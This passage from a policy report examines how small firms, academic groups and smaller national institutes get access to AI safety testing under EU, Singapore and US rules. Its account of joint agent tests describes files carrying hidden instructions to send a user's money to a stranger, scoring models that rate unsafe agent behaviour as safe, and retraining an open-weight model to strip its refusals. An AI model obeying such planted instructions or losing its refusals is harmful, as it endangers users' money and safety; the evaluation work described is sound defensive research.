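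The paper's percentages describe Arena alone. A government institute has no votes to distribute, and it can test whether a model can break into a network without a series of battles between models. The 112% gain doesn't measure how much a lab could improve a safety score by training on the test questions. Choosing among versions that really differ also has a different value in safety testing, because the public benefits if a lab tests ten versions and releases the least dangerous one, provided the test measures the danger well.

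## Small developers in the European Union and Singapore

The European Union and Singapore both offer small firms public help with testing. EU law imposes duties on the developers of powerful models and risky products, and gives small firms cheaper or simpler ways to meet some of them. Singapore relies on voluntary testing and pairs companies that use AI with commercial testers. Most of the help in both places is for finished products, so a small team that trains its own model benefits less than a firm that builds on someone else's.

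### What EU law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and another for AI systems, the products that people build with them. The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks.

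The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), regardless of the developer's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about a sixteenth of the threshold.

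Most small firms cannot afford to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million processor-hours and cost about $14 million. A ten-person firm funded only by its sales could not pay that, but a start-up with rich investors could.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the category. It says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. In principle, this covers a small but capable model that would be left out based on a count of operations alone.

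The threshold may also cover too many models. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, or at least to give developers a fast way to contest the presumption.

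The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not grant that request. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the articles on the threshold, the ordinary model duties or the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can still change the threshold without a new law.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give information to companies that build on their models. Developers that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that are licensed only for research use or that pose systemic risk.

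So a small developer below the threshold doesn't have to arrange an outside test, whether its model is open-weight or closed. It has to document its own tests only if the model is closed.

### The rule on outside evaluators

Developers above the threshold that sign the code's safety chapter must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant danger, experience of testing models and proper information security. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which stops it from training its model on the test questions. Charnock and colleagues derived their three access levels from the code's wording.

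The developer has to give the evaluator access, time and an adequate compute budget. A start-up whose model crossed the threshold might therefore have to provide something like $400,000 in tokens, as in the first section's example of a long agent test, in addition to any fee.

The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. To use this exception, the developer compares the new model with a reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. The new model must score no higher, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full process.

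This exception favours established labs. The code requires a developer to know the reference model well, and presumes this if the developer built the model itself. Google could compare a small update with its own previous model. A start-up releasing its first large model has no predecessor, and it can't use a rival's closed model unless the rival shares the parameters and everything else needed for a full risk assessment. Downloading an open-weight model would give it only some of that information.

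The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still fails to appoint one, it can go ahead without one but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Small firms could end up relying on this exception, since METR and Apollo have few staff available. The exception spares them a duty they can't meet, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators leads to fewer outside tests rather than later releases. Finding an evaluator and running the test would also take eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations: 20 business days for the call for evaluators and 20 for the test, the length the code considers appropriate for most risks.

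Smaller signatories of the code can contact the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, for help arranging outside evaluation. The office "may provide support or resources", but the code doesn't specify the kind or amount, and the office can decline. Smaller signatories may also be exempt from some reporting commitments. Both provisions matter only to the few small firms whose models pose systemic risk.

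### A free place in a sandbox

Many more small firms build products that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. These firms have to show that their products meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. They also extended the Act's simplified documentation form, originally meant for small firms, to somewhat larger ones. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* puts the upper limit for relief at 750 employees and €150 million in revenue.

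A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test an AI product under an authority's supervision for a limited time, sometimes with real users. Firms that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the EU AI Act while they take part, but they remain liable for any harm to others.

According to the European Commission's *Article 58*, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, get access free of charge, although authorities can recover exceptional costs. The EU generally defines SMEs as firms with fewer than 250 employees and either annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

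The detailed rules came out on 11 November 2026. Their introductory text, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), says authorities should tell small firms about exceptional costs in advance. Authorities can charge larger companies the actual cost of their participation. A firm with 400 employees can therefore qualify for the simplified form but still have to pay for the sandbox.

SMEs with an office in the EU get priority if they meet the selection criteria. Authorities consider how novel the product is, how much they would learn from it, how it would benefit the public and how many participants they can handle. Newmoney, a Greek business news site, reports that the product must not be on the market yet, or must have changed substantially since its launch. A ten-person firm with an unusual diagnostic tool might do well under these criteria, but the authority would learn little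 from another chatbot for booking appointments.

At the end, the firm gets an exit report and written proof of what it did. Neither counts as approval, and the firm can't presume that its product complies with the Act, but other authorities should take both into account, which may shorten a later assessment. The report becomes public only if the firm and the authority agree.

Few sandboxes have served anyone yet. Every member state originally had to have one by 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed the deadline by a year. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any. These figures account for 26 of the 27 member states, and more sandboxes may have opened since.

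Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems. If every member state took the same number, the EU would have room for 324 at a time. However, in December 2025 the Spanish authority published compliance guidelines based on its experience with the sandbox, so firms outside it can benefit too.

Studies suggest that earlier sandboxes for financial technology reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment. But according to Marcelin, the World Bank has warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits. He adds that national authorities may have unequal resources and that firms might choose the least strict sandbox. The November rules set common selection criteria and templates intended to prevent this.

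A sandbox examines whether a particular product can comply with the law, so even a good one would not replace the tests that AISI and METR run. For example, a team that trained a capable chemistry model could take part with a product based on it, and nobody would necessarily check whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

### Testing sites, suppliers and the AI Office's experts

The free services in a sandbox are mainly guidance, procedural support and supervision. A company testing a fruit-picking robot also needs a field, equipment and someone to measure the results. The EU supports Testing and Experimentation Facilities for this kind of work in healthcare, manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. The November rules encourage authorities to work with these facilities and to provide testing infrastructure or refer firms to it.

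They do not set the facilities' prices or promise free use. A small firm should ask for the price of physical tests before it agrees to a sandbox plan, since the tests may cost money even though the sandbox place is free.

The July amendments may also help small firms test products they build on other companies' systems. When a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk product, the original provider must tell the firm about known limitations and failures and give it targeted technical access for testing. A company that sells a model for use in a high-risk product must also agree in writing what technical access it will provide. Companies that break these rules risk fines.

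The original provider's duty to share information could be more useful than a sandbox to a start-up whose hiring tool depends on a frontier lab's model, because the start-up could demand information it now has to request as a favour. But the provider has no such duty if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and large providers have an obvious reason to say so in their terms. The duty also takes effect only when the postponed high-risk rules do.

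The AI Office uses outside experts to get information it needs for enforcement, and they do not run a testing service for small firms. METR has a contract to help it assess loss-of-control risks, and the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. Unlike AISI, the Commission can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses.

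The amendments give the AI Office another testing role that could affect small developers directly. The Office now oversees most products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a product is high-risk and needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale, the Office arranges one through an approved testing body, and the developer pays that body. The Act requires assessment fees to reflect a small firm's size, so a small developer should get a discount.

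The table separates the legal promises from what a small firm could use in late 2026.

| Help | What the rules provide | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National sandbox | Every member state must offer one, free for SMEs | Spain's opened in 2025; the deadline for all is August 2027 |
| EU-wide sandbox | The AI Office may open one and must then give smaller firms priority | Optional, with no deadline |
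| Sector testing facilities | Sandbox authorities are encouraged to work with them | The sandbox rules set no prices |
| Technical access from a supplier | Duty to support testing of high-risk products | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Help with finding an outside evaluator | The AI Office may support smaller signatories of the code | At the AI Office's discretion, for models with systemic risk |

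### Singapore's paired tests

Singapore's government offered more practical help in 2025. That February, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates digital industries, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, covered ten industries. The organisers published their report and 17 case studies on 29 May.

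AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out five ground rules:

- The application uses at least one language model or a model that also handles other media.
- It is already live or about to go live.
- The work consists of technical tests, not a review of procedures.
- The tests cover the application, not just the underlying model.
- The tester did not build or deploy the application.

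The organisers focused on applications because they believed most work on AI testing dealt with models. A product built on a safe, capable model can still be bad. For example, a customer-service tool might find the right document 95% of the time, its model might read it correctly 97% of the time, and the company's database might record the answer correctly 98% of the time. If these errors are independent, the tool gets everything right in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98). Customers therefore see a failure rate of about 10%, although the model fails only 3% of the time.

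The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. For example, the foundation says a healthcare application can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk. A stricter limit can make testing much more expensive. To be 95% confident that a tool makes errors in fewer than 1% of its summaries of patient records, a tester would need to check 299 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors. For a helpdesk with a 5% limit, 59 would be enough. At ten minutes per summary, the first check would take a doctor about 50 hours, and the second would take a helpdesk expert about 10 hours.

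This need for expert time fits one of the organisers' main conclusions. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. The foundation's Shameek Kundu said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". Free software can certainly reduce the engineering work for small firms, but if the organisers are right, it can't do the whole job.

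The ground rules do not specify who pays the tester. This affects independence as well as cost, because the fifth rule excludes a tester that built the product but does not exclude one that depends on the deployer for its income. Testing firms had a reason to charge little for taking part, since IMDA wanted the pilot to help their market grow and a published case study could attract customers. Firms can afford low prices for a few early clients, but not permanently for every start-up.

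The organisers planned to use what they learned from the 17 applications to improve Moonshot, the foundation's open-source testing software, and to prepare for the accreditation of testers. IMDA also drafted a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit's first version covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of private data and attacks that manipulate the application.

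A firm using the kit would check whether the patient-record tool invents an allergy, makes offensive remarks, reveals another patient's details or obeys an instruction hidden in a document. A ten-person firm could run these checks with its own staff. It would still have to decide how many errors a doctor could accept, and the pilot's organisers thought that decision required experts.

A longer-running programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025. It also connects companies that build or deploy generative AI with specialist testers, which makes it closer to a matching service than to an EU sandbox. It aims to make AI easier to adopt, inform testing standards and support a market for outside testing. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, described the programme as ongoing in May 2026.

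### What a ten-person firm would receive

A firm with ten employees and a new AI product would get different things from the two programmes.

| | EU national sandbox | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the product | Not yet on the market, or substantially changed | Live or about to go live |
| Who works with the firm | A public authority, sometimes with a testing site | A commercial testing firm |
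| Main question | Can the product comply with the law? | Does the product work reliably? |
| Price to the firm | Free, apart from exceptional costs and possibly outside testing | Not fixed by the ground rules |
| What the firm has at the end | An exit report that may speed up a legal assessment | Technical findings it can use to fix the product |
| Separate test of the underlying model | Not the main purpose | Not required |

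The sandbox is probably worth more to a firm that makes a hiring tool for European employers. Such a firm's largest risk is misunderstanding a complicated law, and it could not easily buy a regulator's view of its product elsewhere. A firm whose product is already in use and sometimes gives wrong answers would benefit more from Singapore's approach, because a specialist would look for the cause.

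Neither programme suits a team of ten that trains a small language model and publishes the weights without building a product. The team has no application for Singapore's testers to test, and because its model is below the EU threshold, it does not have to arrange an outside test. It can run Inspect Evals or ask MLCommons for a grade, but neither programme offers an experienced evaluator to look for dangerous abilities.

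The number of places matters as much as the terms. Singapore's pilot tested 17 applications and Spain's sandbox began with 12 systems, so most small firms will know both programmes only through their published guidance. Singapore published case studies less than four months after launch, while EU countries have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. But EU law entitles small firms that are admitted to free access, and a government can't quietly end that entitlement when funding runs out, as it could with a pilot.

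### The case for exempting small firms

US states that regulate frontier models also ask less of smaller companies. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California and New York use the same two thresholds for their stricter duties, though New York adds a third, more than $100 million in compute costs, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A smaller company that exceeds the compute threshold still has some duties but needs no audit. Illinois's annual audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, so it doesn't necessarily include a new test of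 the model.

The best argument for such exemptions is that the cost of a check depends far more on the model than on the developer's income. If an audit and an outside evaluation together cost $500,000, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $5 million would spend 10%. The smaller company might decide not to train the model, or might sell itself to a larger rival. A rule with no exemptions could leave the frontier labs with fewer competitors without making their own models any safer.

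Evaluators' time is also limited. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Testing 200 models for four weeks each would take 800 team-weeks, or about 17 teams working for a year. Without an exemption, evaluators might have to spend less time on the models most likely to cause serious harm.

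But a revenue threshold can exempt the models that most need a test before release, because a developer that earns little can still build a dangerous model. A start-up can train a very capable model with investors' money before it has many customers. A developer that gives away its weights may earn almost nothing from them, and nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Illinois at least counts affiliates' revenue, which stops a large company from avoiding an audit by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

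Compute thresholds follow a model's likely abilities more closely but, like AISI's criterion for choosing models, they miss specialised models that need little compute. They may also miss small firms that improve other companies' models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois includes material modifications to an earlier model in its compute count. Depending on how regulators read this, a start-up that retrains a very large open-weight model might exceed the compute threshold, but low revenue would still exempt it from the audit.

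The EU's power to designate a model below its threshold is a better safeguard in theory. But the Commission can use it only if it learns that a little-known model is unusually capable, and nobody is required to run the test that would reveal this. The experts who led the code's drafting thought the AI Office lacked the capacity even to follow frontier developments, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

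A short screening test would address both sides' main concerns. Developers of general-purpose models above a fairly low compute threshold could run a few standard tests of hacking and biological knowledge, and only models with high scores would go on to a full outside evaluation. The code already uses quick benchmarks in a similar way to decide whether a new model resembles a safe one. The tests need not cost much, since AISI's ten attempts at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 in tokens.

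A cheap test can underestimate a model's capabilities, and a developer testing its own model might not try very hard to find them, so the passing score would need a wide margin and a public body would have to repeat some of the tests. The screen would also miss specialised models unless the rules covered them separately. Even so, it would identify a larger number of dangerous models than a rule based only on revenue. A small firm's low income is a good reason for the public to pay for its test, as the EU does with sandbox places, rather than to exempt a capable model from testing.

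## Academic groups and the joint tests of national institutes

The EU and Singapore designed their programmes for firms with a product to sell. Academic groups and government institutes in smaller countries usually want to test models that someone else has made. They may know things that a large institute doesn't, such as how local fraudsters work or what a polite refusal sounds like in Farsi, but they often depend on others for processors and access to models.

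Adan and colleagues examined how this borrowing affects an evaluator's control. Their November 2026 paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national institutes, most of them in high-income countries. Several of the richer institutes did not have full control of their own work, which suggests that a lack of resources is not the only thing limiting the African evaluators.

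### How the study worked

Adan and colleagues searched for projects dated between November 2022 and December 2025. They started with more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to judge. Ten of the projects tested models or benchmarks. The other two criticised an existing benchmark or reviewed published studies without running a model.

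Three researchers coded every project separately and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They recorded who held design authority over the tests and who held infrastructure authority over the resources the tests relied on. They also rated how independent the African evaluators were.

| Independence | What the evaluator controls |
|---|---|
| None | No documented control over what to test, how to run it or what to publish |
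| Minimal | Contributes content, but can't run or continue the evaluation |
| Partial | Controls design and publication, but a provider can withdraw the resources |
| High | Controls design, running and publication, and only a shortage of resources limits it |

For the joint tests, the researchers made one record for each member institute in each exercise, 29 in all. Each record shows whether the institute led the work, designed new parts of it, or only did translation, labelling and analysis. It also shows whether the institute ran any models itself or worked on another institute's results. Seven of the 29 records are nearly empty because the report on the earliest exercise names only its three leads.

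Public documents can't show whether an institute ran a model without this being reported, or whether an institute that only labelled answers wanted that job or had no choice. The joint tests also aren't a fully independent check on the African findings, because two of the twelve African projects are Kenya's work in joint tests.

### Three joint exercises

The institutes belong to NAAIMES, a network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network had published three joint exercises by October 2026.

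| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models in each half |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
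| Others recorded as running models | None | Australia | Australia, France, Korea, EU AI Office |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes divided the language work. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. Singapore then ran the prompts on both models with Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its judgements in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up changed the results.

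The hacking half of that exercise was larger, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

The agent exercise used models that could call simulated tools. Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Other tasks were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the hidden instruction, but failed if it also refused the innocent task.

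In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some of the other members ran some tests, and others ran none. The table counts only the exercises in which an institute has a recorded role.

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| UK | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
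| US | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Letting one institute run most of the tests makes technical sense because small changes in method can change the results a lot, as AISI had already found. Ten institutes with different set-ups might produce scores that can't be compared. Running the tests centrally also saves each member from building its own platform, but it leaves the lead institutes with most of the practical experience.

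Smaller groups of members can divide the work differently. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that the two countries' institutes completed their own test of how agents handle sensitive data in routine office tasks.

### Kenya and Canada

In the multilingual exercise, Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Its role grew in the agent exercise, for which it wrote ten new fraud tasks, about an eighth of the fraud total, and the simulated tools for them. The new tasks included phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran the fraud tests, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Kenya also helped analyse the records of the hacking tests.

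Four institutes, those of Australia, France, Kenya and Korea, designed substantial parts of the agent exercise without leading it. Kenya's is the only one of the four with no recorded model runs. Singapore's rules and scoring tools also determined whether an agent passed Kenya's tasks. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports, but Adan and colleagues record credit separately from independence, because being named as an author doesn't give anyone the means to repeat a test.

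France's part in the same exercise shows that an institute that runs models can test its own ideas. Singapore had instructed the judging model to identify the type of task, although the testers already knew it. France wrote shorter instructions without that step, added a question about failed tools, and tried them in a complete run on a model it hosted itself. By the published record, Kenya would have had to ask Singapore to try an equally good idea about Kiswahili.

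Canada is the main evidence that national income alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it is a high-income country and also has no recorded model runs. It translated or checked prompts, labelled answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and later helped analyse the hacking records. Income could still be a reason for Kenya's position. Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages while Kenya may have lacked the processors, and the documents wouldn't show the difference.

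Roles can change quickly. France, Korea and the EU AI Office had no recorded model runs in the February 2025 exercise but ran tests in the next one, in July. Kenya's role also grew over those five months, but only in design.

Kenya may also be freer to repeat the multilingual exercise than its recorded role suggests. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for it to do so, but the network published the prompts and scoring methods through Moonshot, and both models are open-weight. Each language had up to 699 prompts, so testing both models in Kiswahili would produce up to 1,398 answers. At 500 output tokens per answer and $20 per million tokens, generating them would cost about $14. Labelling them at two minutes each would take one person about 47 hours. Staff time is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to repeating the test than compute or permission.

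The agent exercise would be harder to repeat, since it included a closed model and the published report doesn't name any of the models tested.

Adan and colleagues suggest that in future exercises each participant should lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and get direct access to models and compute for several years on written terms. They also suggest that participants should be able to publish separately and keep using the tasks and tools they helped to build. The leads would give up almost nothing by allowing this reuse. Letting each institute set its own scoring would be a bigger concession, because it would make results from different groups of tasks harder to compare.

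### When the automated scorer is wrong

People can't read every record of a large test in nine languages, so the institutes wanted to know whether a model could judge the agents instead. Two models and human labellers judged the same records. The disagreement rate is the number of tasks on which a person and a model gave different verdicts, divided by the number of tasks that the person could judge.

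UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one scoring model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. The other disagreed on 23% to 41%, with an average of about 28%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates in most categories. Each agent had 156 tasks per language, so a rate of 15% means about 23 disagreements and 41% means about 64.

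By a rough comparison, the scorer at the high end of that range was less accurate than one that marked every task as a failure. The agents passed about 35% of tasks overall, so the scores from marking every task as a failure would have differed from people's about 35% of the time.

The scoring models' errors also mostly involved rating unsafe behaviour as safe. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the models treated the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for details. The human labellers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some of the models passed it because the agent had not finished. For Mandarin, though, both models were stricter than the human labellers.

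The human verdicts were imperfect too, because labellers disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The scores come from a single run for each model and language, and some agents failed because a translated tool no longer matched its task.

Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control, but they acknowledge that their records can't show that one caused the other. A simpler explanation is that models are weaker in Telugu than in French. One of the scoring models officially supports only English, and it would have been just as weak in Kiswahili if Kenya had run it.

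The multilingual exercise also doesn't fit the pattern well. Its scoring model disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan helped lead the exercise. Telugu was second, at 15.0%. An institute can have considerable control over a test and still get an unreliable scorer for its own language. However, that control makes it easier to replace the scorer, because the institute can rerun the test.

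### Three academic benchmarks

Academic teams in Africa had more say in designing their tests than Kenya's institute did. Three of these teams differed mainly in where they got their resources.

| | Uhura | IrokoBench | SAfriSenti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Masakhane | Masakhane | South African universities |
| Content | School science and truthfulness questions in six African languages | Reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tasks in 17 African languages | More than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages, labelled by sentiment |
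| Main resources | Free OpenAI credits | Five short-term sources | University computers, paid cloud services and volunteers |
| Rated independence | Partial | Partial | High |

Masakhane, a grassroots research organisation that also works with MLCommons, translated two English benchmarks to make Uhura. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their online services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of Uhura's co-authors. The team controlled the design and published its results. However, it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended its access.

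IrokoBench depended on the Lacuna Fund, Oracle, OpenAI, a Google academic programme and a grant from Cohere's research arm. Having five sponsors can protect a project against losing one, but the Lacuna Fund pays for datasets and Oracle's credits pay for processors, so one can't easily replace the other. Each source required a separate application and had its own end date. Masakhane would need to apply again to test a new generation of models.

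The SAfriSenti team had no special funding, so no sponsor could stop its work. It adapted existing multilingual models to recognise positive and negative tweets, and ran them on university computers and self-funded cloud services. Because it relied on volunteers to label the tweets, it could not make the collection much larger.

SAfriSenti is good evidence that a university can run an independent evaluation cheaply. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because classifying a tweet as positive takes a much smaller model than planning a cyber-attack. The team was independent partly because it chose models it could run itself. A university that wanted to test a closed frontier model would still need the developer's permission, even if it had ample computing power.

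Compute is not always the obstacle. Under a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of processor time to test how much data a speech recognition system needs. At a few dollars an hour, that is less than $100. A University of Barcelona team used data from hospitals in five African countries and a single consumer-grade graphics card to test a model for reading fetal scans. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but all the analysis took place in Spain. The hospitals could probably have found one graphics card, but they lacked the specialists and a say in the design.

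### Why control of the design was not enough

Three Masakhane benchmarks, Uhura, IrokoBench and AfroBench, had African-led design but used outside resources, and each received a rating of partial independence. The Sunbird and SAfriSenti teams controlled both their design and their resources and received a high rating. None of the twelve projects was rated above partial independence if it controlled only its design.

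A test is useful only for as long as someone can run it, and when a company releases a new model, Masakhane may have no credits left to run its questions. It also can't inspect the internals of a closed model to find out why an answer was wrong. A team that expects to apply to the same company next year has some reason to avoid embarrassing it, much as METR and Apollo do.

Part of the finding follows from the definitions, however. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and they acknowledge that this builds in some of the link. The overlap is larger than they suggest, because they define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on resources that a provider can withdraw. That is nearly the same as having design authority without infrastructure authority, so a team in that position was almost bound to be rated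 partially independent.

The cases still show how often teams end up in that position and why. None of the projects has documented access to a closed model before its release or to its internal workings, so all their evidence about such models came too late to affect a release. None of them has its own compute, permanent staff and a multi-year mandate together on a lasting basis. Kenya's institute has the staff and the mandate but, as far as the public record shows, no dedicated compute.

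Another weakness is that Adan and colleagues treat charitable grants, unlike company credits, as fully the evaluator's own. This distinction is reasonable for a single study, but a foundation can stop the next one by not renewing its grant, just as a company can by not renewing its credits.

### What $1,000 in credits buys

Researchers elsewhere can apply to the company programmes that the African teams used. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer free credits for safety research, usually up to $1,000. Neither programme gives access to unreleased models.

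| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usual maximum | $1,000 | $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Decisions | Every three months | Every month |
| Expiry | After 12 months | Not stated |
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Researchers working on safety and alignment topics the company considers high priority |
| Exempt from usage rules | No | No |

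The OpenAI terms come from the company's application page and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, and the Anthropic terms come from *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). OpenAI particularly wants to help researchers with little money, but both companies exclude countries where they don't offer their models. Adan and colleagues list OpenAI's publication terms as undisclosed, although the application page refers to a sharing and publication policy.

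At $20 per million output tokens, a $1,000 grant pays for 50 million tokens. That is plenty for a test like Uhura, since a researcher could ask a model 12,000 short questions eight times each. But it would pay for only 25 of the 400 agent tasks in the first section's example, leaving a standard error of 10 percentage points. At the larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, the grant would pay for one attempt at one task.

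The credits also cover fewer questions in some languages. Models usually break text in less common languages into more tokens, so if a Telugu question needs twice as many tokens as its English version, the researcher can ask only half as many questions.

An academic who needs more has to apply again and wait. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week, and doesn't reply to those it rejects. It says it leaves out unreleased models to keep a free programme of this size sustainable, and reserves them for a few partners that test models before release. Researchers can separately ask to use some retired models at the normal price, which helps them repeat old experiments.

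Both companies are more generous to scientists who want to use AI than these limits suggest. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000, as part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists computer science as an eligible field, so some safety researchers could qualify. But a chat subscription is poorly suited to sending thousands of test prompts. Anthropic has a similar programme that gives credits for scientific work, but it also excludes unreleased models and exemptions from its usage rules.

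### Public compute and restricted models

Governments can give academics compute that doesn't come from the company they are evaluating. The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, offers researchers computing time for this kind of work. In Africa, by contrast, only 5% of AI talent has adequate computing resources, according to a United Nations estimate cited by Adan and colleagues.

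Public processors are most useful for open-weight models. A university group with enough processor time could retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro to stop it refusing requests, and then measure how dangerous the retrained model is. CAISI and AISI have not published a test of that kind. The group would not need DeepSeek's approval, but it would need careful security and probably its university's approval.

Academics who study closed models depend on the access each company allows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven developers. DeepSeek and Meta had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published only those of weaker models. OpenAI let the public fine-tune some models through an online service. Anthropic had given employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group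 Redwood Research.

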